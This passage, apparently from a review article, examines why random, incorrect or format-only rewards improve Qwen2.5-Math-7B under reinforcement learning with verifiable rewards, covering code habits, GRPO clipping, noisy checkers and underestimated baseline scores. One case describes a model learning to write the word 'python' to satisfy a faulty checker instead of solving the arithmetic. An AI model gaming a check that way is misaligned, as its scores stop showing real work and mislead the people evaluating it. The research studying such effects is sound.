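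If answers with code are right twice as often as answers without it, a model could improve simply by writing code more often. The share of answers with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps with every reward except the random one. It rose more slowly with random rewards and peaked at 95.6%. With correct rewards, it later fell as the model became better at solving problems in ordinary language.

Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 questions by whether the model used code before training and after 150 steps. On average across the five rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from questions where it switched from ordinary language to code. Working back from the sizes and scores of their groups gives a separate figure for each reward:

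| Reward | Extra questions solved after 150 steps | Of these, on questions that switched to code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 144 | 36 | 25% |
| Majority vote | 135 | 68 | 50% |
| Incorrect label | 121 | 71 | 59% |
| Format | 110 | 83 | 75% |
| Random | 78 | 64 | 82% |

With random rewards, the switch to code accounts for most of the improvement, but with correct rewards it accounts for a quarter. The two runs therefore reach similar scores in different ways, as drug and placebo may have done in the trial that van Die and colleagues analysed. The difference between the scores understates how much the correct reward changed the model.

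These shares do not prove that code caused the improvement, because the sorting uses the model's behaviour after training. Some of the improvement also occurred without code. In the random-reward run, the model answered 33 questions in ordinary language both before and after training, and its correct answers on those rose from 15 to 31.

### Forcing Python and forbidding it

Shao and colleagues tested whether code causes the improvement by changing the amount of code directly. They first did this without training, by making each model begin its answer with a sentence saying it would use Python.

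| Model | Normal prompt | Forced Python | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.4 | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 60.4 | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 22.2 | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | 7.8 | −1.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 15.2 | −21.6 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B about 70% as much as training with random rewards did, and half as much as training with correct rewards. The same sentence made most other models perform worse, which is consistent with their having no useful habit of writing code.

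In a second experiment, an answer earned a reward whenever it contained the word "python". Within 20 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers. Its score rose at least as much as it had with the forced prompt, while models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family improved little.

The third experiment discouraged code by rewarding an answer only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python". If code fully explained the gains from spurious rewards, those rewards should have stopped working. The format reward did stop working. The incorrect-label reward was as effective as before on MATH-500, but its gains shrank on harder tests. The correct reward also still worked.

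Code reasoning is therefore only one of several causes of the improvement. Shao and colleagues found that less repetition was another. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to get stuck repeating themselves, and rewarding any answer that didn't repeat a string more than ten times also raised their scores.

Some of the clearest evidence that spurious rewards work through a model's existing habits comes from OLMo2-7B-SFT, a supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B. The model used code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code. The format and incorrect-label rewards lowered its score. When Shao and colleagues added the ban on code, the same two rewards raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively.

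Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards favour code over the model's other behaviours because of clipping, a limit that GRPO places on each update. Others dispute this explanation.

### How much information a noisy reward contains

In practice, the programs that check a model's answers give rewards that are right some of the time, which places them between a perfect reward and a random one. A checker may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", or accept faulty code because its tests are too weak.

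Two error rates describe such a checker. The false-positive rate is the probability that a wrong answer gets a reward. The false-negative rate is the probability that a correct answer gets none. Gupta and Joshi combine them in a number that statisticians call Youden's index:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A correct answer receives a reward with probability 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer receives one with probability equal to the false-positive rate. J is the first probability minus the second. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so only J can move the model towards correct answers.

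A perfect checker has a J of 1. A coin flip rewards half of the wrong answers and withholds the reward from half of the correct ones, so J is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. J is zero at any other odds too. For example, if every answer has a 30% chance of a reward, the false-positive rate is 0.3 and the false-negative rate is 0.7. On average, a random reward should teach the model nothing about which answers are right.

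Shao and colleagues point out that when a model is usually right, random rewards reinforce mostly correct answers but also penalise mostly correct answers. The two effects cancel, so the model's accuracy is not a reason to expect random rewards to help it.

The incorrect-label reward never rewards a correct answer, provided the labels really are wrong, so its false-negative rate is 1. J is then zero or negative, and the model should get worse. The format reward initially carries some information about correctness. The untreated Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave answers in a readable format 78.9% of the time and correct answers 49.4% of the time. If only readable answers can count as correct, 29.5 of the 50.6 wrong answers in every hundred were also readable, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.58, a false-negative rate of zero and a J of about 0.42. As the model learns the format, J falls towards zero.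 The random reward is therefore a better placebo than the format reward in the early steps.

Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematical analysis by Rad and colleagues, which predicts that a model learns at a speed proportional to J when J is positive, drifts when J is zero, and collapses when J is negative. Rad and colleagues' own coding experiments agreed with this, although false positives did more damage than false negatives. At a J of 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a clean reward.

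By this analysis, Qwen2.5-Math-7B should have gained nothing from the random reward and lost accuracy with the incorrect labels, but it gained 21.4 and 24.1 points respectively. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a strong tendency in the starting model can outweigh the effect predicted from J.

### Changing the dose

Doses between the full intervention and the placebo can show whether an apparent lack of effect is real.

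Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed on some training questions, so that wrong answers earned a 1 and right answers a 0. With the rewards reversed on 40% of the training questions, the model still scored 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards.

From a starting score of 4.82%, the noisy reward produced 95% of the gain from the clean one, although J had fallen from 1 to 0.2. This looks like another near-tie. But when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 50% of the questions, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing.

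Taken together, these results show that the whole improvement depended on information in the reward, but that a small amount of it was nearly enough. Rad and colleagues explain that a weaker signal slows learning but doesn't change its end point, so a long enough run reaches almost the same result. An experimenter who compared only the clean reward with the 40% condition might have concluded that the reward hardly mattered.

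Lv and colleagues' 50% condition seems to contradict Shao and colleagues' success with random rewards, but Lv and colleagues used a general-purpose model, a different algorithm and noise that affected all the answers to a question together. They also used a different test, on which Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.82%, whereas Shao and colleagues measured a starting score of 41.6% for the same model on MATH-500. The lower score is probably mostly due to how the model presents its answers, so much of its later gain may come from fixing that.

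Other models tolerate less noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions, although J was still 0.4 and the theory therefore predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues, whose experiments Gupta and Joshi also cover, found that random reversals lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which both make it harder for a model that learns slowly to catch up.

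The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number, and J does not capture the pattern. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic tasks with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean checker, because the model learned to write the word instead of solving the problem. Rewarding the same word had improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B in an experiment by Shao and colleagues, because that model usually wrote "python" as part of a method that worked.

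### Wrong labels, some of them right

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenged the incorrect-label result. They checked a random sample of 20 of the supposedly wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used and found that 8 were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the right answer written in a different form.

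Zhu and Kang then cleaned the whole set. They used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each question, compared the labels with these lists, and had a second model look for matches that the comparison had missed. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 questions. They checked 100 examples by hand and found no mistakes by the second model. However, their first sample of 20 had more correct labels than the total would suggest. If 16.4% of the labels were correct, a random sample of that size would include 8 or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. The high number may have occurred by chance, or some correct labels may remain in the cleaned set.

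When trained on the cleaned, truly wrong labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct ones. Shao and colleagues had found a gap of 5.0 points. Training on the truly wrong labels also worked no better than training with a format reward. Averaged over five tests, the drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

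Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings of robustness to noise invalid. Their evidence does show that wrong labels are worse than they had seemed, but the original puzzle remains, because the model trained on wrong labels still beat the untreated one on a single attempt at each question. Zhu and Kang also used a learning rate ten times as high as the one Shao and colleagues report, which could explain some of the difference between the gaps in the two studies.

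A further measurement supports the view that wrong labels add no ability. When the model had several attempts at each question and needed only one success, training on wrong labels left it up to 6.1 points below the untreated model, whereas training on correct labels increased the number of questions it could solve. The wrong labels had made the model more consistent on questions it could already solve and less able to solve the others, which appears as an improvement on a test with one attempt per question.

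Zhu and Kang also tried random labels, replacing each answer with a whole number between 1 and 1,000. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untreated model's. Unlike the random reward of Shao and colleagues, which is unrelated to the model's answer, random labels reward the occasional answer that matches an arbitrary number. This may teach the model to guess whole numbers.

Zhu and Kang tested whether ordinary mistakes do similar damage, using a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples and had to correct 62% of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave scores 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones. Mistakes do not always lower scores this much. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison by Zhang in which one set of models trained with weak tests for computer code and another with stricter tests. The weak tests raised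 the reward during training by 8.37 points, but on new problems the two sets of models differed by only 0.20.

### Whether the reward matters

There is good evidence that most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement on MATH-500 from RLVR does not require information about which answers are correct. Random rewards gave the same result at several reward probabilities and in repeated runs with different seeds. The forced-Python prompt, which involves no reward, produced a large part of the same gain.

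This doesn't hold for RLVR in general. Correct rewards were clearly better on the 2025 AIME, they were the only ones that helped OLMo2-7B, and Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when Lv and colleagues reduced J to zero. The reward seems to matter least where the model already has a good method but uses it inconsistently, and where the test can't distinguish using an old method more often from learning a new one.

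Shao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that spurious rewards could bring out strong mathematical reasoning, but they cautioned in the 2026 revision that large gains on Qwen models can arise without any genuine improvement in capability. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examine the starting scores in several studies, including this one. A higher starting score would shrink the gain from every reward.

Nathan Lambert, one of the co-authors, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that the results support the idea that this kind of training mostly extracts behaviour a model already has, at least in academic experiments with little computing power. He expects that companies training on a much larger scale can teach models new behaviour. The random-reward experiments can't settle this, since none of them ran at that scale.

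Shao and colleagues retested two methods that had done well with very little supervision. One treats the model's most common answer as the correct one, and the other trains on a single question. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on other model families. Their inventors had credited the training signal for results that depended heavily on the choice of model. Other work may have the same problem. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family.

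## How a reward without information can still change a model

A random reward has a J of zero, so on average it shouldn't move a model towards correct answers. Yet Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points when trained with one. Some researchers attribute such gains to a rule inside the training algorithm, some to luck, and others to abilities that the model already had but rarely used. So far, none of these explanations accounts for every experiment.

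### Why random rewards cancel on average

In GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model writes four answers that receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to each of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It therefore makes every token in the first and fourth answers more likely, including any mistakes, and every token in the other two less likely.

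If coin flips produced these rewards, the opposite set (0, 1, 1, 0) was equally likely and would have reversed the sign of all four advantages. Each answer's expected advantage is therefore zero. The same is true of a biased coin, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero and every answer is equally likely to be rewarded.

For the same reason, random rewards don't help an accurate model, even though most of the answers they reinforce are correct. If 12 of 16 answers are correct and half of all answers are rewarded at random, GRPO on average reinforces six correct answers and two wrong ones, and discourages the same number of each.

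Mao, Yu and colleagues prove a more general version in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. If two training runs have the same random draws but different answer keys, they produce exactly the same model, because training never uses the key. Any improvement must therefore come from the model, the prompts or the algorithm.

The cancellation holds only on average. In any single update, some answers get more reward than others by chance, and the model shifts toward those answers. The next update starts from the changed model, so a run can drift far from its starting point.

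Mao and colleagues add that random updates can shift a model's behaviour even on average, because probabilities respond unevenly to them. In an invented example, an option has a probability of 0.9, and an update is equally likely to raise or lower the model's internal score for it by 1. Raising the score increases the probability to 0.96, but lowering it reduces the probability to 0.77, so the average falls to 0.86. Such shifts can help or harm performance, and the mathematics doesn't determine which.

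### The clipping explanation

Shao and colleagues proposed that the push comes from clipping, a rule that discourages GRPO from changing a model too much at once. In their runs, the model writes 16 answers to each of 64 questions, then learns from these 1,024 answers in eight updates. After the first update, it is no longer quite the model that wrote the answers. GRPO measures the difference for each token with the ratio

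ρ = token's probability now / token's probability when the model wrote it

and tries to maximise

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. With the usual clip ratio ε of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. A token in a rewarded answer therefore gets no further push upwards once its ρ passes 1.2, and a token in a penalised answer gets no further push downwards once its ρ drops below 0.8.

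A token with a probability of 0.8 can therefore rise by 0.16, to 0.96, before the upward push stops, while a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise by only 0.02, to 0.12. According to Interconnects, an earlier team had noticed this in training with correct rewards and worried that it stops models from exploring unusual answers.

These two numbers alone don't explain why random rewards should make likely tokens more likely, since the lower limit also scales with the probability. In the derivation by Shao and colleagues, random upward and downward pushes cancel while ρ stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2 only the downward pushes remain, and below 0.8 only the upward ones, so clipping moves a token's probability back towards its old value.

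A very likely token can pass the lower clipping limit but not the upper one. A token that starts with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to pass the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping can only push its probability up. A token that starts at 0.02 passes the upper limit at 0.024, so clipping can also push it down. Over many updates, this should make the model concentrate on whatever it already tended to write.

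Clipping strengthens a model's most common habits, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B include solving problems in Python, an approach that usually works. Clipping has the same effect on other models, but it doesn't help them if their most common habits are no better than the alternatives. This would explain why random rewards help some models and not others.

Clipping slows the growth of rare behaviour but doesn't prevent it, because the limits reset with each new batch of answers. A token whose probability rose by 20% in every batch would go from 0.1 to 0.62 in ten batches.

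### Runs without clipping

To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways. In separate runs, they deleted it from the code, used all 1,024 answers in a single update, or had the model answer only eight questions at a time, which yields just enough answers for one update. The last two methods work because ρ is always 1 when there is only one update per batch, which leaves nothing to clip.

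With clipping, accuracy and the use of code rose as before, and the model also assigned a higher average probability to the tokens it wrote. Without clipping, that probability stayed roughly level, and none of the three methods produced a robust improvement within 650 steps.

Across runs with different seeds, accuracy improved consistently with clipping but varied widely when the researchers deleted clipping from the code. Without it, some runs happened to reach high scores and others got worse, with no meaningful improvement on average.

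The runs with one update per batch stayed within a narrow range, but they are a weaker test because they may not have had time to drift. They made an eighth as many updates per step, so 650 steps contained about as many updates as 81 ordinary steps.

In the lucky runs, models gained a lot from random rewards without clipping. Judging by the averages, clipping seems to make these occasional gains dependable. In 2025, Shao and colleagues called this a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the abstract of their 2026 revision they give the clipping bias as the explanation.

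### Algorithms that ignore random rewards

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, kept the random rewards but varied the algorithm, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four. Two of them, RLoo and REBEL, are designed to follow the true direction of improvement, which does not exist under random rewards. RLoo subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward, without clipping or dividing by the standard deviation.

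With RLoo and REBEL, performance stayed flat under random rewards and rose only with correct ones. With GRPO and its predecessor PPO, which both use clipping, random rewards changed performance considerably. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another.

In a toy problem with two options that are equally good on average, a simple algorithm called REINFORCE did not drift towards either option, while GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start. This supports the clipping explanation in a setting with no language, mathematics or test answers to remember.

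Unlike RLOO, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and uses clipping. The division can't create a preference under random rewards, because the expected advantage is still zero, so clipping is the more likely cause.

Oertell and colleagues conclude that researchers should be cautious about claims that rest on GRPO or PPO. They also used different settings from Shao and colleagues, stopping answers at 1,024 tokens, training on other questions, and using a fifth of the learning rate and half the batch size. These differences could explain why GRPO reliably helped in Shao and colleagues' study but sometimes helped and sometimes hurt in theirs.

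### Evidence against clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained the same model and say they used the same settings as Shao and colleagues, except for the prompt. In their runs, accuracy sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of the tokens.

They also calculated that, at these settings, the ordinary part of an update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They conclude that clipping can't provide a meaningful learning signal.

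The calculation doesn't settle whether clipping matters. Under random rewards, the ordinary part of the update points in a different direction each time, while a bias would keep pushing the same way. The total effect of random steps grows with the square root of their number, so a steady push one seventeenth as large would catch up after about 17², or roughly 290, updates. Shao and colleagues made about 2,400 updates in 300 steps. The true correction could be much smaller than the bound allows, so clipping may still be unimportant, but the training runs are better evidence for that than the bound is.

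According to Chen and colleagues, clipping lowers the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible answers. In their runs, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. For a model choosing between two options, they calculate that training on random rewards without clipping tends to lower entropy if the likelier option has a probability below 0.824, and to raise it if that probability is higher.

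Lower entropy does not fully explain the gains, because accuracy also rose in runs where entropy increased. Other researchers have improved models by deliberately making them more confident, but this helps only if the answers the model already tends to give are mostly right. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME questions, which are much harder for it, accuracy fluctuated with little improvement.

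Stronger models did better on the same AIME questions. QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers, both improved early in training. In a separate run without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but around step 150 its updates grew out of control and its accuracy collapsed. Clipping therefore didn't cause the gain in this run, though it would have protected it.

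Chen and colleagues take the Llama result as evidence that contamination doesn't explain the gains, but they also report MATH-500 contamination in both the original Llama model and its teacher model. Their result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is more useful. That model may also be contaminated, but it didn't make similar gains, so contamination alone isn't enough to produce them.

### Do stronger models lose less?

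To explain why stronger models benefit more, Chen and colleagues propose a model of what they call reward misalignment. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct. With correct rewards, the correct answers together would receive a total of n(1 − n/G) above the group average. Random rewards usually give them less, and the shortfall is the "damage". Its expected size is

expected damage = n(G − n)/G

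with a variance of n(G − n)/(4G). For groups of 16 answers, the formulas give:

| Correct answers | Total under correct rewards | Expected damage | Expected total under random rewards | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 |

Chen and colleagues argue that a model with 14 correct answers is more likely to improve than one with 8 because it takes less damage. But the expected damage always equals the total that correct rewards would have given, so both models are left with an expected total of zero. The stronger model loses less only because it had less to gain. A very weak model with 2 correct answers takes the same damage as the one with 14.

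The formulas predict steadier training for stronger models, and the researchers did see smoother curves for models that start near 70% accuracy than for those that start near 50%. The predicted difference is small, though, since going from 8 correct answers to 11 lowers the standard deviation by 7%. The account may help explain why some runs are steadier than others, but it doesn't explain why accuracy would rise.

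### Two models, the same answers and the same rewards

Mao and colleagues tested whether a model's current accuracy can explain its response to random rewards. They used two checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo2-7B. One came from the end of its main training on general text. The other came 5 billion tokens later, early in a stage that used more text chosen for quality and particular tasks.

Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to arithmetic word problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on each set, with identical random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates. They tested the resulting models on 200 new problems.

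| Source of the answers | Trained model | Starting score (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one from both sets of answers. Within each set, the two models learned from the same mistakes and accidental rewards, so something about the model itself must explain the difference. The quality of the answers may matter too, since both models gained more on average from the later checkpoint's answers.

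The experiment counts against memorised answers as a complete explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random-reward training on Qwen models activates shortcuts to remembered answers, but in this experiment the researchers generated the problems themselves. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of clipping, which depends on the probabilities each model assigns.

The later checkpoint had recently seen text that included grade-school mathematics problems similar in style to the new ones, so it had probably learned ways of solving such problems that it didn't yet use reliably.

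### Training on prompts without questions

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. One version of the prompt kept the instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line, while the other was entirely random tokens. They trained a still later checkpoint of OLMo2-7B on each version with random rewards and 32 seeds. The checkpoint scored 20.5% at the start.

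The best run with the instruction finished at 68.5%, while every recorded score without it was between 14.5% and 23%. The pattern was the same in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Neither version contained a problem to solve, so the model can't have improved by working out or remembering answers to the training questions. Random updates alone aren't enough to explain the improvement, because both versions had them. The instruction seems to make the model write something like a mathematical solution, and the random rewards then change how it writes such solutions.

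The change could be fairly shallow. The test used the same instruction and cut off every answer after 96 tokens, so a model that learned to write shorter solutions might score higher without getting better at arithmetic. A change in the final line's layout is a less likely cause, because the main scoring method also accepted answers in other forms.

The choice of real prompts also matters. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards on either 100 maths problems or 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, the model improved with the maths problems, but with the chat prompts it improved little on one maths test and got worse on another. The two sets differ in both size and subject, so either could explain the different results.

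Clay and colleagues suggest that training on a narrow set of prompts keeps reinforcing the same kind of answer. If the model already tends to answer such prompts correctly, even a random reward can strengthen that tendency.

### Reachability

Mao and colleagues define a model's "reachability" as the highest average score that any permitted training procedure can achieve from the model's current state within a fixed budget. Training with random rewards never consults the answer key, so its average gain is a lower limit on how much the model can improve when only procedures that don't consult the key are permitted.

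A model's current score can be a poor guide to how much training will improve it. Two OLMo checkpoints both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other.

The researchers followed OLMo2-7B through its original training and described three stages. After 34 billion tokens, the model was "dormant" and gained less than a point from either correct or random rewards. By the end of its main training, at 3,896 billion tokens, it was "receptive", gaining an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones. Five billion tokens later, it was "autodidactic", or self-taught, and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards alone.

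The effect of random rewards was unstable in this last stage. Across 12 checkpoints from the later part of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. This may help explain why Shao and colleagues found no benefit from random rewards in the finished OLMo2-7B.

Reachability describes how a model responds to training but doesn't explain why. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may be superficial, and that the model may only have learned a more reliable way of producing answers it could already give.

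### The best run and the average run

The most striking numbers in these experiments come from the best of many runs. When the later OLMo checkpoint learned from the earlier one's answers, its best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, a gain of 66.5 points. The average gain over all 16 runs was 4.5 points, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average.

An average can also hide differences between runs. The average gain of 26.8 points in the self-taught stage came mostly from four of the eight runs, which finished between 59.0% and 77.5%.

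Picking the best run also brings back the information that random rewards were meant to remove, because someone has to check the answers to know which run is best. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing one of eight runs can introduce up to three bits of information about the answers. Even one bit is enough to choose a good model over a bad one. Their definition of reachability uses averages, and by that measure the effect of random rewards is usually modest and sometimes harmful.

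*Reasoning or Memorization?* found no steady improvement on new problems. The OLMo results are compatible with that finding, since large gains occur but are far from steady.

The most plausible account combines several of these explanations. Random rewards still change a model, and it can improve if it can easily shift to a useful way of answering. Clipping can then favour that way of answering if the model also uses it often, but Shao's and Chen's runs conflict, so it is unclear how much this matters. Neither the model's accuracy nor its confidence is enough to predict the result.

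A random reward can therefore change the model, so a single run with it is a poor control. If scores under random rewards can rise or fall by many points depending on the seed, the difference between one run with correct rewards and one with random rewards is weak evidence of how much correct rewards help.

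## Re-measuring the starting model and the test

A starting score that is 15 points too low makes the gain from training look 15 points too large. Researchers can look for this error without a placebo arm or any other new training, by retesting the untreated model or checking whether the test questions can show what the study claims.

In *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) rechecked the starting models' scores for seven widely shared papers. These included the random-reward study by Shao and colleagues, a study that trained a model on a single example, and three that rewarded a model for its own confidence.

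### Starting scores that were too low

Chandak and colleagues compared each paper's score for the untrained model with Alibaba's official figures for its Qwen models, or with *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, a standardised re-evaluation by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025). Most of the papers reported a far lower starting score. In quite a few, even the trained model's reported score was lower than the untrained model's score under good test conditions.

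They mostly blame ordinary test settings, though they had to guess at the causes from the papers' descriptions. A prompt can format the questions in a way that doesn't suit the model, and the program that reads the answers can miss a correct one in an unexpected place. The wrong temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, can lower accuracy, and a tight limit on output length can cut answers off. Leaving worked examples out of the prompt can also lower the score, because they help a model present its answers properly.

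Reinforcement learning can repair much of this damage. An ordinary reward for correct answers goes only to answers that the checking program can read, so training teaches the model to write readable answers within the limit. Its score then rises even if the model is no better at mathematics. Chandak and colleagues object that a better prompt could have done the same without training.

Shao and colleagues used a starting score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The table shows the gains recalculated from the higher starting score.

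| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4 | Gain over 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Majority vote | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Incorrect label | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Format | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The random reward now produces 46% of the gain from correct rewards instead of 74%. Correct rewards still add 7.7 points more than the random reward, because both runs began with the same model and the starting score cancels out. With a placebo arm, an error in the starting score therefore doesn't change the estimate of what correct rewards add, but it can still undermine the claim that random rewards produce most of the gain.

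The model trained with the format reward ends up about where it started. In the first version of the paper, the model gained 16.4 points, which would put it slightly above 64.3.

These recalculated gains are only rough because they combine scores from two different set-ups. Better test conditions might also raise the trained models' scores, and if they added 15 points to every score, the original gains would all be correct.

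### One model with many starting scores

*Reasoning or Memorization?* measured how much the prompt format affects a model's score. Chat models are trained to expect a template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, which has not had this training, and using the official template lowered its score on MATH-500 from 72.2% to 50.6%.

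Removing the template raised the score by 21.6 points, about as much as Shao and colleagues gained by training on random rewards. The change barely affected the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, which scored 82.2% with the template and 83.6% without it.

The same researchers also repeated the training with several rewards. They concluded that the apparent gains came largely from adapting to the template, since the trained model mostly just reached the score that the untrained model already got without the template.

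Even meaningless text in the prompt can raise a model's score. The Spurious Rewards team, which ran the random-reward study, put placeholder text from the typesetting program LaTeX in front of the questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 than with Qwen's default prompt. The placeholder also beat the prompt that Hochlehnert and colleagues had used, so the untrained model can score higher than their 64.3%.

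The scores below all come from the same untrained model and the same 500 questions.

| Test set-up | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Official template, average of 16 answers (*Reasoning or Memorization?*) | 48.8 |
| Normal prompt (Shao and colleagues) | 49.4 |
| Official template, likeliest word at each step (*Reasoning or Memorization?*) | 50.6 |
| Standardised set-up (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | 64.3 |
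| Prompt that forces Python (Shao and colleagues) | 64.4 |
| No template, average of 16 answers (*Reasoning or Memorization?*) | 68.5 |
| No template, likeliest word at each step (*Reasoning or Memorization?*) | 72.2 |

The Spurious Rewards team replies that language models are known to be sensitive to prompts, which makes absolute scores hard to compare between papers, and that its own results held up with several prompts. This is a fair defence of the claim that random rewards change the model, but a weaker one of the claim that they bring out reasoning that is otherwise hard to reach, because removing a few markers from the prompt has nearly the same effect.

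No single score is the true starting point, but if a paper claims that training improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the best score the untrained model reaches with a simple change of prompt. The model trained on random rewards, at 70.8%, does not clearly beat that score.

### Before and after in the same set-up

Hochlehnert and colleagues avoided the problem of mixed set-ups by testing trained and untrained models in the same way, with suitable settings for each.

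They first measured how much scores vary when the model stays the same. They tested nine models with 20 seeds each. The seed affected only the random choices a model makes while answering. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on the smallest tests, such as the 2024 AIME.

Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different computer clusters moved them by up to 8. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests, but several of the studies they reviewed used five or fewer answers per question.

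The next table shows some of their results, with the standard deviation across seeds. R1-Distill-1.5B is a small model already trained on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Open-RS3 and DeepScaleR are versions of it trained further with reinforcement learning, and Oat-Zero-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that was also trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
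|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |
| Alibaba's instruction-trained version | 15.7 ± 3.9 | 10.7 ± 3.8 | 82.9 ± 0.1 |

Open-RS3 shows no clear improvement over its starting model, although its developers reported large gains. Here the mistake was in the score after training. Tu, Wu and colleagues list its reported score on the 2024 AIME as 46.7% in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). But they measured 30.9%, averaged over 32 attempts, which is close to the 29.7% in the table.

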